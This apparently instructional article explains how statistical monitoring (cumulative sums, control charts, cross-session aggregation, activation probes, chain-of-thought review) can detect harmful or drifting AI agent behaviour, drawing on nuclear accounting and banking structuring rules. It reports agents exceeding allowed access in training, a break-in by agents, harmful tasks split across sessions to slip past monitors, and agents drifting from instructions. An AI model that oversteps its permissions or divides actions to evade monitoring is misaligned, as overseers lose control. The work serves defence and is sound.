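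The guarantee delays detection, because the inspector decides only at the end. Avenhaus warns that detecting a loss reliably can conflict with detecting it early. *CuMUF*, accounting software documentation from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, adds that the cumulative test does worse when a loss comes late in the sequence. By then the sum already contains the noise of many clean periods. If the company's agent started taking extra records on day 19 of the 36, it would take 900 in total, and the alarm would catch it 43% of the time. Sandia's *Page’s trend test* describes a popular alternative that performs relatively well across many patterns of loss.

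The IAEA sets separate goals for the two kinds of diversion. One covers the total over the accounting period, and the other calls for periodic checks for abrupt losses. The agency bases the timing of these checks on how quickly someone could turn the material into weapon parts, which it puts at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in used fuel. The example company could set its schedule the same way. It might total payment details every hour, because a thief can use them at once, and skipped tests every month.

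### Cash deposits under $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and the cash paid in, or the cash paid out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count together, so deposits of $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another require a report. Weekend deposits count as made on the next business day.

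Congress backed this rule with a criminal penalty in 1986. The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it an offence to split transactions to avoid a report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

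A customer can commit the offence of structuring even if the daily sum that the bank must compute stays below the threshold. According to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, structuring can involve any amount, several banks and several days. In the manual's example, a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday, so the daily sum never passes $10,000. The bank should not assume that the customer is structuring, but it may need to examine the account's history and what else it knows about the customer.

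A fixed one-day window makes the rule easy to apply and audit, and leaves longer patterns to human judgement. The company could divide the work similarly, with an automatic daily total and a slower review of totals over weeks. A prosecutor must prove that the customer meant to avoid a report, but the company doesn't need to prove intent, because five thousand copied records a day are a problem whether the agent meant to stay under a threshold or misread its instructions.

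### Monitors that read many actions together

Many harms have no obvious unit to count and add up, so a monitor has to read a series of actions and judge their combined effect. This can be necessary even within one run. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) describes a language-model monitor that judged a covert file transfer harmless when it saw only the agent's low-level actions, but recognised it as malicious when it also saw the agent's reasoning. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a monitor trained to follow a whole conversation, infer what the user wants, and give the assistant feedback before each reply.

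Anthropic needed to look across many conversations when it let Claude operate computers in October 2024. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Each click looks the same in both cases. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025), describe the company's method:

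1. A language model summarises each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and any effects in the real world.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with references to typical interactions.
3. The model also assigns the report a level of harm, which determines whether a person reviews it.

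Ordinary classifiers give each interaction a score, and Sumers and colleagues point out that a score discards the details needed to recognise a click farm. A thousand low scores look the same whether they come from a thousand testers or one fraudster. A classifier also detects only the harms its developers trained it on. The summarising model had a list of harms too, but with instructions to flag anything else plainly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover.

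Anthropic's staff compared a sample of first-stage summaries with the original interactions and rated 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. Sumers and colleagues give no such figures for the second stage, which matters more for harm visible only in aggregate. They say reviewers found the reports "highly reliable", but reviewers went back to the original interactions when a report suggested a violation, so this check would rarely reveal a pattern the report had missed. The worst misuse they found, apart from activity by known testers, was a small amount of advertising spam.

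Summarizing each of the example company's 1,000 daily runs in 300 tokens would produce 300,000 tokens a day, compared with 100 million for the traces. But a summary that reads "looked up customer details to resolve the ticket" omits the number of customers, so a thousand accurate summaries like it would hide the theft of 5,000 records. The company should have an ordinary program count the records accessed in each run and add the number to the summary.

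Two studies from 2026 test monitors that work across sessions or accounts. Both found that monitors limited to one session or transcript miss much more when someone deliberately divides a harmful task. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a provider with many thousands of users. A language model first scores each request for suspicion between 0 and 1. The system then converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When the highest scores in a group total more than a set threshold, a second language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to block the latest one. A request that looks suspicious by itself also goes to the second model.

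Several moderate scores can therefore trigger a review that none of them would trigger alone. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of the divided cyberattacks, compared with 75% for a monitor that read one transcript at a time, at similar false alarm rates. It also caught them about 30% earlier. The system added almost no delay to around 99% of requests, because it compares each new request with a summary of each group and seldom calls the second model.

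The gain is modest, and Brown and colleagues report that it shrinks as harmless traffic grows. Their streams contained 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, but a large provider would have far more per harmful one. As harmless traffic grows, more innocent requests happen to resemble the harmful ones, which makes a suspicious group harder to distinguish.

Giving one model the entire log does not ensure that it will connect actions across sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three monitors. The first judged each session separately, the second read every incoming message in order, and the third kept only the 50 fragments it ranked as most significant. On a set of cases rewritten to make the harm harder to see within a single session, the first two lost about half their detection rate, while the third did not show a similar drop. The second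 monitor missed the connection even though the full log fitted easily into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set, and it used one family of models and unrefined prompts. Like any trigger, a short memory can miss fragments that look ordinary, because the monitor no longer sees anything ranked outside the top 50. Still, the result suggests that reading a full log is different from totaling what it contains. A program that adds up 36 daily counts gives each one full weight, while a model reading a long log may overlook the few lines that matter. The company should use a count wherever it can define one, and use the language model for patterns it cannot count.

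### Deciding what to add up

A total depends on which actions are counted together. If an agent copies five customers' details in each of 1,000 runs in a day, the total is 5 per run and 5,000 for the day. If the company divides that work equally among twenty agents with separate accounts, each account's total is 250 a day. But if all the records go to one outside address, the total for that address is still 5,000.

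Adding up everything also adds up the noise, so it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the company has twenty agents, each normally reading 1,000 records a day with a standard deviation of 100, as in the 36-day example. The table shows the chance of detection after 36 days, with the overall false alarm chance held at about 5%.

| What the company totals | One agent reads 50 extra a day | All twenty read 15 extra a day |
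|---|---|---|
| Each agent separately | 57% | 43% |
| All twenty together | 16% | 99% |

When one agent misbehaves, the ordinary variation of the other nineteen hides it in the combined total. A separate total for each agent does better, but falls short of the earlier 91% because each of the twenty alarms needs a higher threshold to avoid twenty times as many false alarms. When all the agents misbehave slightly, perhaps because they run the same model, only the combined total shows it clearly. The company therefore needs both combined and separate totals, just as it needs both daily and longer ones.

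Banks have had to decide when to treat separate customers as one. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. If the businesses share staff and premises, or one repeatedly pays the other's bills, the bank can drop that presumption, and from then on it adds their transactions together. In FinCEN's example, deposits of $6,000 by one such company and $5,000 by another on the same day require a report for $11,000.

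Similar evidence could link agents, such as two accounts using the same password, sending data to the same address or taking instructions from the same parent agent. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes a rule for linking a suspected intruder's sessions. When a session ends, the system looks for earlier ones that used the same identity or credential. It scores each by how recent it was and whether the two sessions make sense as successive stages of one intrusion, then merges those with high enough scores. The paper does not implement the rule, so nobody yet knows how often it would merge unrelated sessions.

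If every agent at the company uses one service account, a rule based on accounts would also wrongly merge all their work. Brown and colleagues' method groups requests by similar content instead, but two engineers fixing the same common fault will also send similar requests. FinCEN acknowledges that no rule covers every case, and leaves banks to decide using what they know about their customers.

Some links are missing because nobody recorded them, as with the password that an earlier run left in a file. Azarafrooz notes that databases and queues can also carry values from one session to another with no record of their origin. To connect the sessions, the company would have to record each value's origin along with the value.

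The company can compute totals it did not plan for if it logs, for each action, the time, the run, the account and credential, the person or agent that requested the work, the records involved and the destination of any data sent out. An investigator who learns months later that stolen records went to a particular address can then total everything sent there, across all runs and agents. These logs also let staff follow one person's activity across many tasks, so access to them needs strict limits. Anthropic applies the same access rules to its summaries as to the original conversations.

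## Slow drift in behaviour

An alarm on a 36-day total works best when the misbehaviour lasts all 36 days. Drift, a gradual change in which no single step looks abnormal, rarely has a clear starting date. The company therefore also needs an alarm that can run indefinitely and detect a small change whenever it begins. Manufacturers have used control charts this way since the 1920s to tell when a machine is slipping out of adjustment.

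### Comparing behaviour with a baseline

Suppose the example company lets its agent decide which fixes need new tests. In about 100 of its 1,000 daily runs, the agent writes no tests because the fix is trivial. The daily number of runs without tests has a standard deviation (σ) of 10. Then the agent starts to omit tests for a few fixes that need them, and the average rises to 110.

Each of these runs resembles thousands of earlier ones. Only their frequency has changed, so a reviewer needs a baseline for how often such runs occurred when the agent was behaving acceptably. A log of notable events doesn't provide one. If the log keeps only failed tests, an agent that writes fewer tests will produce fewer entries, which looks like an improvement.

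Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends monitoring deployed language models much as a factory monitors production. The operator scores each interaction, learns how the score behaves during a reference period, and sets an alarm for lasting departures from that pattern. In ordinary review, by contrast, a reviewer judges whether one answer or action was acceptable.

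### Three control charts

Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, devised the simplest chart. It compares each observation xₜ with fixed limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the baseline mean μ, and raises an alarm if

|xₜ − μ| > 3σ

The company's alarm fires if the daily count goes above 130 or below 70. It checks each day's count separately, so thirty slightly high counts in a row have no more effect than one.

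The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) does carry information forward. Each day it mixes the new count with the previous average:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

With λ = 0.2, today's count has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and the count from the day before that 12.8%. Averaging removes much of the daily noise, so the limits can be narrower. They settle at μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)), where L sets the false alarm rate. With L = 2.938, the company's limits are 90.2 and 109.8.

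E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954. It adds up how far each observation exceeds the baseline, after subtracting an allowance k:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − μ)/σ − k)

The alarm fires when S passes a limit h. Operators usually set k to half the shift they most want to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation, and h is often 5. In the company's units, this means adding each day's count minus 105, resetting the sum to zero whenever it would go negative, and raising an alarm above 50. A second sum, with the signs reversed, detects falls.

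While the agent behaves normally, an average day lowers the sum by 5, so it keeps returning to zero. Once the average count reaches 110, a typical day adds 5, and the sum reaches 50 in about ten days. Because the sum cannot go below zero, months of good behaviour don't offset later misbehaviour. The trend test that Sandia describes for nuclear accounts is a version of the same chart.

The table shows the EWMA, starting at 100, and the CUSUM, starting at zero, for ten days after the shift.

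| Day | Runs without new tests | EWMA (alarm above 109.8) | CUSUM (alarm above 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 100.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 117 | 104.0 | 12 |
| 3 | 109 | 105.0 | 16 |
| 4 | 98 | 103.6 | 9 |
| 5 | 121 | 107.1 | 25 |
| 6 | 112 | 108.1 | 32 |
| 7 | 101 | 106.7 | 28 |
| 8 | 116 | 108.5 | 39 |
| 9 | 108 | 108.4 | 42 |
| 10 | 119 | 110.5, alarm | 56, alarm |

The highest count was 121, well inside Shewhart's limits. The CUSUM also helps an investigator decide where to start reading. It was last at zero on day 1, so the change probably began soon after. Dividing the final sum by the nine days it took to build up, and adding 105, gives an estimated new average of 111, close to the true 110.

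### How long each chart takes

Statisticians compare charts by the average number of observations before an alarm. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives these averages for the settings above.

| Shift in the average | Shewhart | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 | 10 |
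| 2σ | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 5σ | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The EWMA and the CUSUM detect a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with slightly fewer false alarms. Their advantage disappears when the shift reaches about three standard deviations, so operators often run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together.

After staff correct a problem, they can restart the CUSUM at half its limit instead of at zero, in case the correction failed. This reduces the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.4. It also makes false alarms slightly more frequent, reducing the average time between them from 465 observations to 430.

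The figures assume that the observations are independent and that the operator knows the true baseline. In practice, the operator estimates the baseline from past data, and a small error in σ has a large effect. If the company believes σ is 9 when it is really 10, its Shewhart chart will raise a false alarm every 144 days on average instead of every 370. Wider limits reduce this risk but slightly delay detection.

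The table also describes a sudden, lasting shift, but drift usually builds up gradually. Suppose the average daily number of runs without new tests rises by one every ten days. It takes 50 days to pass 105, the level at which the CUSUM starts to climb on a typical day. By then the agent has left out tests it should have written in about 130 runs. Some harm therefore occurs before even a sensitive chart responds.

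### Averages and samples

Suppose the company stores only one number for every ten days. It could keep the count from every tenth day or the average of all ten. Both logs are the same size, but the log of averages reveals a shift of one standard deviation much sooner.

| Record | Average delay | False alarm about once every |
|---|---|---|
| Every day's count, CUSUM with limit 5 | 10 days | 465 days |
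| Every day's count, CUSUM with limit 7.3 | 15 days | 4,650 days |
| Average of each ten days, Shewhart chart | 18 days | 3,700 days |
| Every tenth day's count, CUSUM with limit 5 | 104 days | 4,650 days |

With only every tenth count, the CUSUM still needs about ten observations, which take more than 100 days to collect. Averaging each block of ten daily counts instead reduces the standard deviation from 10 to 3.2, so a shift of 10 is more than three standard deviations. A simple Shewhart chart then detects the shift in about 18 days, or slightly more if it begins partway through a block. This is nearly as fast as using every daily count with a similar false alarm rate.

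Sampling runs also hides the shift, because random sampling adds noise. If the company keeps complete traces of a random 10% of runs, the shift is only a third of a standard deviation. Even a CUSUM tuned to a shift that small, with a false alarm every 465 days, would take about two months on average to detect it. A complete count, which needs only a few bytes a day, reveals the same shift in ten days.

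A complete count can therefore be more useful than a detailed sample for detecting drift. But the count cannot explain the change. A reviewer would need some of the traces to learn whether the agent was omitting necessary tests or the customers were reporting more trivial faults. When each observation uses a lot of resources, a version of the CUSUM can skip some observations while its sum is low.

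### Baselines that move

Normal work also changes, so many detectors keep updating their baseline. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of detection methods, distinguishes a fixed reference window, which keeps the same data until someone resets it, from a sliding one, which always covers the most recent data. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) describes a comparison of e-commerce data in which a fixed reference took much less computing.

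A sliding reference can hide slow drift because it moves with the drift. In the company's case, the daily average rises by one run every ten days. After a year it is 136.5, or 3.65 standard deviations above the original baseline. But a detector that compares each day with the average of the previous 30 finds an excess of only about 1.6 runs on any day. That is less than the CUSUM's allowance of 5, so its sum has no tendency to grow, however long the drift continues. The trigger that compared each reading with the previous one failed for the same reason.

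A fixed reference catches this drift but also flags legitimate change. If customers begin to report more spelling mistakes in July, the number of runs without new tests may properly rise to 140. Until staff set a new baseline, the Shewhart alarm would fire on 84% of days, and they might start to ignore it.

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that answered questions and learned from one another while some of the correct answers changed. A chart with a fixed baseline raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. A chart with a sliding baseline avoided most of these and detected an agent that suddenly began to give useless answers. When an agent made the same change gradually, the limits moved with it, so the chart missed the change, and the other agents' accuracy slowly fell.

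Helm and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that any monitor faces this trade-off. The conjecture applies most clearly to a monitor that uses only the agents' behaviour. The company has other information, such as the dates of model updates and the kinds of ticket customers sent. It can keep a fixed baseline and replace it only after someone reviews recent runs and records a reason for the change. It should also keep the original baseline, because ten separately approved increases of 5 runs add up to 50.

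Another remedy is to hold the work constant. Helm and colleagues put the same questions to their agents at each point in time. The company could have its agent fix the same 50 old tickets every month in a copy of its systems. If the agent wrote fewer tests for them than before, changes in customers' requests could not explain the drop. This check would still miss drift that appears only in new kinds of work.

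### Drift within a single run

An agent can also drift during one long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report*, using a simulated investment firm. Each agent received a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the firm's investments, and then worked through a series of trading quarters. In some tests, news and emails pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit. In others, it had to pursue the competing goal for a time and then return to the original one.

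The researchers scored drift against a baseline run without these complications. If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares in the baseline run but 60% in the test, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2. They scored inaction separately, by how many unsuitable shares the agent still held when it should have sold them.

All four models drifted to some degree, although the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift through inaction tended to be larger than drift through action. In one set of tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost no unsuitable shares but increasingly failed to sell those it already had. A log of trades would have missed this failure, because keeping a share involves no trade. A reviewer could have found the problem in a snapshot of the portfolio, but only if they knew what the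 agent should have held.

When Arike and colleagues filled the earlier part of the run with one repeated token, the agents drifted much less, so the length of the text alone did not explain the drift. They favour the explanation that the agents copied the pattern of their own earlier actions, but most of the correlations supporting it were not statistically significant.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure on the original test. But several of them drifted when they took over a task from a weaker agent that had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. After one such handover, most models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old holdings. Replacing a drifting model partway through a task therefore may not correct the drift.

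Coding agents have also drifted over fewer steps. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents twelve programming tasks in a row and an instruction to follow throughout. In one experiment, they instructed the agent to save time by omitting a repeated security check, while the code contained comments in favour of keeping it. GPT-5 mini complied at first, but by the ninth task it was violating the instruction in every run. A reviewer who checked only the first task would have missed the change. So would one who looked only for insecure code, because the agent broke its instruction by including a security check.

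Control charts have trouble with fast drift. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested CUSUM and four other detectors on 100-turn conversations in which a model had to keep track of facts such as the stock in several warehouses. When three older or smaller models were given the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. The decline began at once, before a detector could establish a baseline.

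Quality measures that don't require a known correct answer gave little warning. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, the similarity score for its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and its logical coherence score fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model working from the wrong stock figure can still reason consistently, so a monitor that looks only for erratic answers would miss the error.

Combining conversations helped, for the same reason that averaging ten days did. In simulations that started from 80% accuracy, a drop had to be about 50 percentage points to show up reliably in a single conversation. Combining six conversations at each turn lowered that threshold to 20 points, and combining eighteen lowered it to 10. Şenol had too few stable conversations to confirm the false alarm rate on real data. Still, the example company completes 1,000 runs a day, so it could compare the tenth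 action with the ninetieth across many runs and find a tendency to drift that no single run would show.

### Stable counts and rising severity

The clearest evidence of drift at an AI developer comes from training, when a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for success. The reward makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on a break-in by its agents to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. During its investigation, OpenAI reviewed the recorded reasoning from training runs that had contributed to the model mainly responsible.

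In one of those runs, agents increasingly probed and exploited the computer systems around them in ways their tasks did not allow. OpenAI attributes this partly to tasks that were faulty or impossible to do as intended. One agent had to set the time of a social media post to a particular value, using an interface that could not do this. It got administrator access, changed the time, and received a reward.

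In the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI plotted the serious cases on an expanded scale, which suggests that they remained a small part of the total. The evidence covers only one run, and the reviewers already knew what sort of behaviour to look for. It would also exclude any reasoning that the model never wrote down.

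A chart of the total can miss such a change. Suppose the company's agents send one another 100 unauthorised messages a week, one of which contains customer data. Later they still send 100, but ten contain customer data. The chart of all messages stays flat and triggers no alarm, while a separate count of those containing customer data rises tenfold. If such messages normally arrived independently at an average of one a week, ten or more would appear by chance in about one week in nine million.

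The company therefore needs a separate count for each level of severity. It should grade every message, because a small random sample would contain few or none of the rare serious ones.

If the company uses a language model to judge severity and later replaces it with a stricter one, the number of serious cases will rise even if the agents behave exactly as before. Staff can check for this by having both models grade the same old messages. A reliable trend requires one model to grade the whole period, which is possible only if the company has kept the messages. OpenAI could look for a rise in severity afterwards because it still had the agents' reasoning from earlier in training, whereas weekly totals would have shown only that the number of cases was flat.

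## Sparse records of a model's internal states

OpenAI could review its agents' past reasoning because text takes up little space. Activations, the model's internal numbers, take up so much more that developers almost never store them whole. They keep small extracts or summaries instead, which lose information in much the same ways as thinned action logs.

### The size of a full record

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer passes a list of numbers to the next, and the length of that list is the model's width. Suppose the example company runs its own copy of a model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, and stores each number in two bytes. Each token then produces

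60 × 8,192 × 2 = 983,040 bytes

or about 1 megabyte. A run of a million tokens would produce about 1 terabyte. The company's runs are shorter, at 100,000 tokens, but 1,000 of them a day would still produce 98 terabytes, compared with 400 megabytes of text. Even this leaves out the many intermediate numbers that the model computes inside each layer.

Researchers who build tools for interpreting activations face the same problem. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that text takes 2 bytes per token and the activations it needed take about 8,000, so its developers generated activations as they went along and did not save them. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes saving them instead. Activations for 8 billion tokens took about 110 terabytes for one recording point in one layer of a mid-sized model, and about 19,000 terabytes for every point and layer of two models.

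*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports that researchers can cut this storage by a factor of 8 to 64 if they train repeatedly on a smaller set of activations. That works because one typical activation is as useful to them as another, whereas an investigator needs the activations from a particular run.

### What developers can keep instead

The table compares some smaller records the company could keep. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and outputs a score for a property, such as whether a request is malicious.

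| Record | Size per day | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 layers, every token | 98 TB | only the numbers inside each layer |
| One layer, every token | 1.6 TB | anything visible only in other layers |
| One layer, last token of each action | 1.6 GB | whatever happened at other tokens |
| All layers, 200 tokens around each of ten probe alarms | 2 GB | everything that set off no alarm |
| One probe score per token | 200 MB | every property except the one the probe measures |
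| Full text, including the chain of thought | 400 MB | whatever the model did not write |

Scores are far smaller than activations, but staff cannot apply a new probe to old runs if they have only an old probe's scores.

A recorder that saves activations only when a probe fires needs a buffer like Hindsight's to include activations from earlier tokens. One gigabyte of memory would hold the activations for about the last 1,000 tokens.

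### How a linear probe works

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x₁ to x_d are the activations at one token in one layer, w₁ to w_d are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the sum s into a score between 0 and 1. For a model of width three, activations of (2, −1, 1), weights of (0.5, 1, 2) and a constant of −1 give s = 1 − 1 + 2 − 1 = 1 and a score of 0.73.

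To train the probe, a developer collects texts with known labels, such as attacks and harmless requests, and runs them through the model. A program then adjusts the probe's weights until the scores separate the two groups as well as possible. Running the finished probe takes very little computation, because the model has already produced the activations.

The probe's weights fit only the model that produced its training data. After an update to that model, the same activations may mean something different, so the company would need to retrain the probe and could not safely compare new scores with old ones.

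### Combining scores over a run

A probe produces a score for every token, but an alarm needs one number for the whole run. The company could use the mean of the scores, the maximum, or the highest average over any ten tokens in a row. The table shows all three for runs of 10,000 tokens in which an ordinary token scores 0.10. The first and third runs contain one harmless token that scores 0.90.

| Run | Mean | Maximum | Highest ten-token average |
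|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.100 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Ten bad tokens in a row, each scoring 0.80 | 0.101 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lasting shift from 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.150 | 0.90 | 0.23 |

The brief spike barely changes the mean, because its ten tokens are averaged with 9,990 ordinary ones. The maximum depends on a single token, so it doesn't show the lasting shift, and it is even higher for the ordinary run than for the run with the spike. The ten-token average shows the spike clearly but the shift only faintly, so a company worried about both should also store the mean.

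Longer runs make the maximum less reliable. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the alarm, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 10% for a run of 100,000, and 63% for a run of a million.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found both problems in a realistic test at Google DeepMind. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and set each probe's threshold using short prompts. In one test, they placed such requests among large amounts of harmless code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

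| How the probe combined its scores | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximums | 0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The moving average in the second row uses the EWMA formula from control charts, with half the weight on the latest token. Switching a linear probe from a mean to a moving average reduced the attacks it missed from nearly all to almost none, but produced many more false alarms. The probe in the last row, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, also learns how much weight to give each token.

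That probe did worse on other tests. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several conversation turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories. Google has since used this research to add probes to Gemini. The study covers only what users send to the model, so it is weak evidence about how well a probe would classify an agent's own actions.

The mean can also be the better choice. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect conversations that could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment. They trained the probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets. Probes that used the mean or a weighted average of all tokens did best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.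 Probes that used only the last token consistently did badly.

With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language-model monitor caught 55%, but the probe used about a millionth of the computation. If 50 of the example company's 1,000 daily runs were high-stakes, a probe with the same accuracy would flag about 22 of them and about ten of the other 950. Real runs would probably be harder to classify, because McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous cases from their data. High-stakes runs don't necessarily involve misbehaviour, so the score is more useful for choosing which runs to review than for detecting misbehaviour.

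Both groups therefore suggest using a probe as a first filter and sending uncertain cases to a language model. In the Google test, sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide.

### A persona that moves during a conversation

A score recorded at every turn can reveal gradual change. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far models move from their usual persona, the helpful assistant that developers train them to play. They had three open models answer questions while playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for each model's ordinary answers. The difference is a direction in activation space, which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along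 the axis is a weighted sum of its activations, as with a linear probe.

Other language models then played users in 100 conversations on each of four topics, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The three models stayed close to their usual position when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This is mildly reassuring for a company whose agent fixes software, but the company's runs contain 100 actions, and the study did not test anything that long.

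The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. A model could therefore drift during an emotional exchange and return when the user asked a practical question. A record of only the last turn would miss this drift, but a record of the model's position at every turn would show it. Each position is a single number that takes up only a few bytes and can be plotted directly on a control chart. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations within each reply, so their measure could still miss a brief change partway through a reply.

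In a separate test, the researchers asked models to play a role, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, but the correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 is too weak to judge a single conversation. For example, models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis still seems to affect behaviour. When the researchers kept activations within a normal range along it, harmful answers to prompts that used role-play to get around a model's training fell by nearly 60%.

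### Recomputing activations from text

The company may not need to store activations. In a standard language model, the activations at a token depend only on the text up to that point and on the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training. An investigator can therefore regenerate the activations by running the recorded text through the same model. Models usually choose each token partly at random, but the transcript records which tokens the model chose, so this randomness doesn't affect the regenerated activations.

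A conventional model has roughly 12 × width² weights in each layer, so a model with 60 layers of width 8,192 has about 48 billion weights, which take up 97 gigabytes. One copy of the model is about as large as the activations from one 100,000-token run. If the company kept that copy and stored 400 megabytes of text a day, it could recompute the activations from any run and apply probes developed after the run.

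Whether this saves money depends on how often someone needs the activations. *Gemma Scope* estimates that storing them for 10 to 100 days typically costs no more than a tenth as much as generating them again. If the figure is exactly a tenth, recomputing is cheaper for a company that investigates fewer than one run in ten, such as ten out of 1,000. Researchers who train many tools on the same activations reuse them constantly, so they have more reason to pay for storage.

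Investigators cannot recompute a model's activations if nobody has kept the weights. Developers update and retire models, and a company that rents one depends on its provider to keep the old version. During training the weights change continually, and developers save only some versions, called checkpoints. An investigator studying behaviour from the middle of training may have only a neighbouring checkpoint, whose activations will differ. The log should therefore identify the exact model version, not just the product name, preferably with a fingerprint of the weights.

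The logged text must also be exactly what the model received. When a long run nears the limit of the model's context window, the surrounding software often replaces earlier messages with a summary or deletes old tool results. If the log contains only the original conversation, the investigator will compute activations for text the model never received. A missing sentence can alter the activations at every later token, so a log that shortens tool results or samples individual actions is not enough. The company needs the full input to each model call, including hidden instructions and reasoning, though it can store repeated text once.

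Even with the right weights and text, recomputed internal states may not match the originals exactly. Computers round after arithmetic operations, so the order of addition can change the result. In one common two-byte format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. The order can change with the chip or the number of requests processed together. Most systems reduce the error by adding at higher precision, but a probe score close to the threshold could still fall on the other side of it when recomputed.

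The company can check for all these problems by saving a few probe scores during each run. If the recomputed scores are close to the saved ones, the investigator has good reason to trust the other recomputed scores. A large difference suggests that the weights, the text or the settings are wrong.

### How much the chain of thought shows

The chain of thought is easier to keep because it is ordinary text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and could become less effective if developers change how they build models. A written reason can also mislead a monitor, as happened in one of the 2026 incidents.

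*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that reasoning text can be useful without being a complete explanation. If the company's agent writes that the access check is in its way, a reviewer has a reason to look at what it did next, whether or not that thought caused the action.

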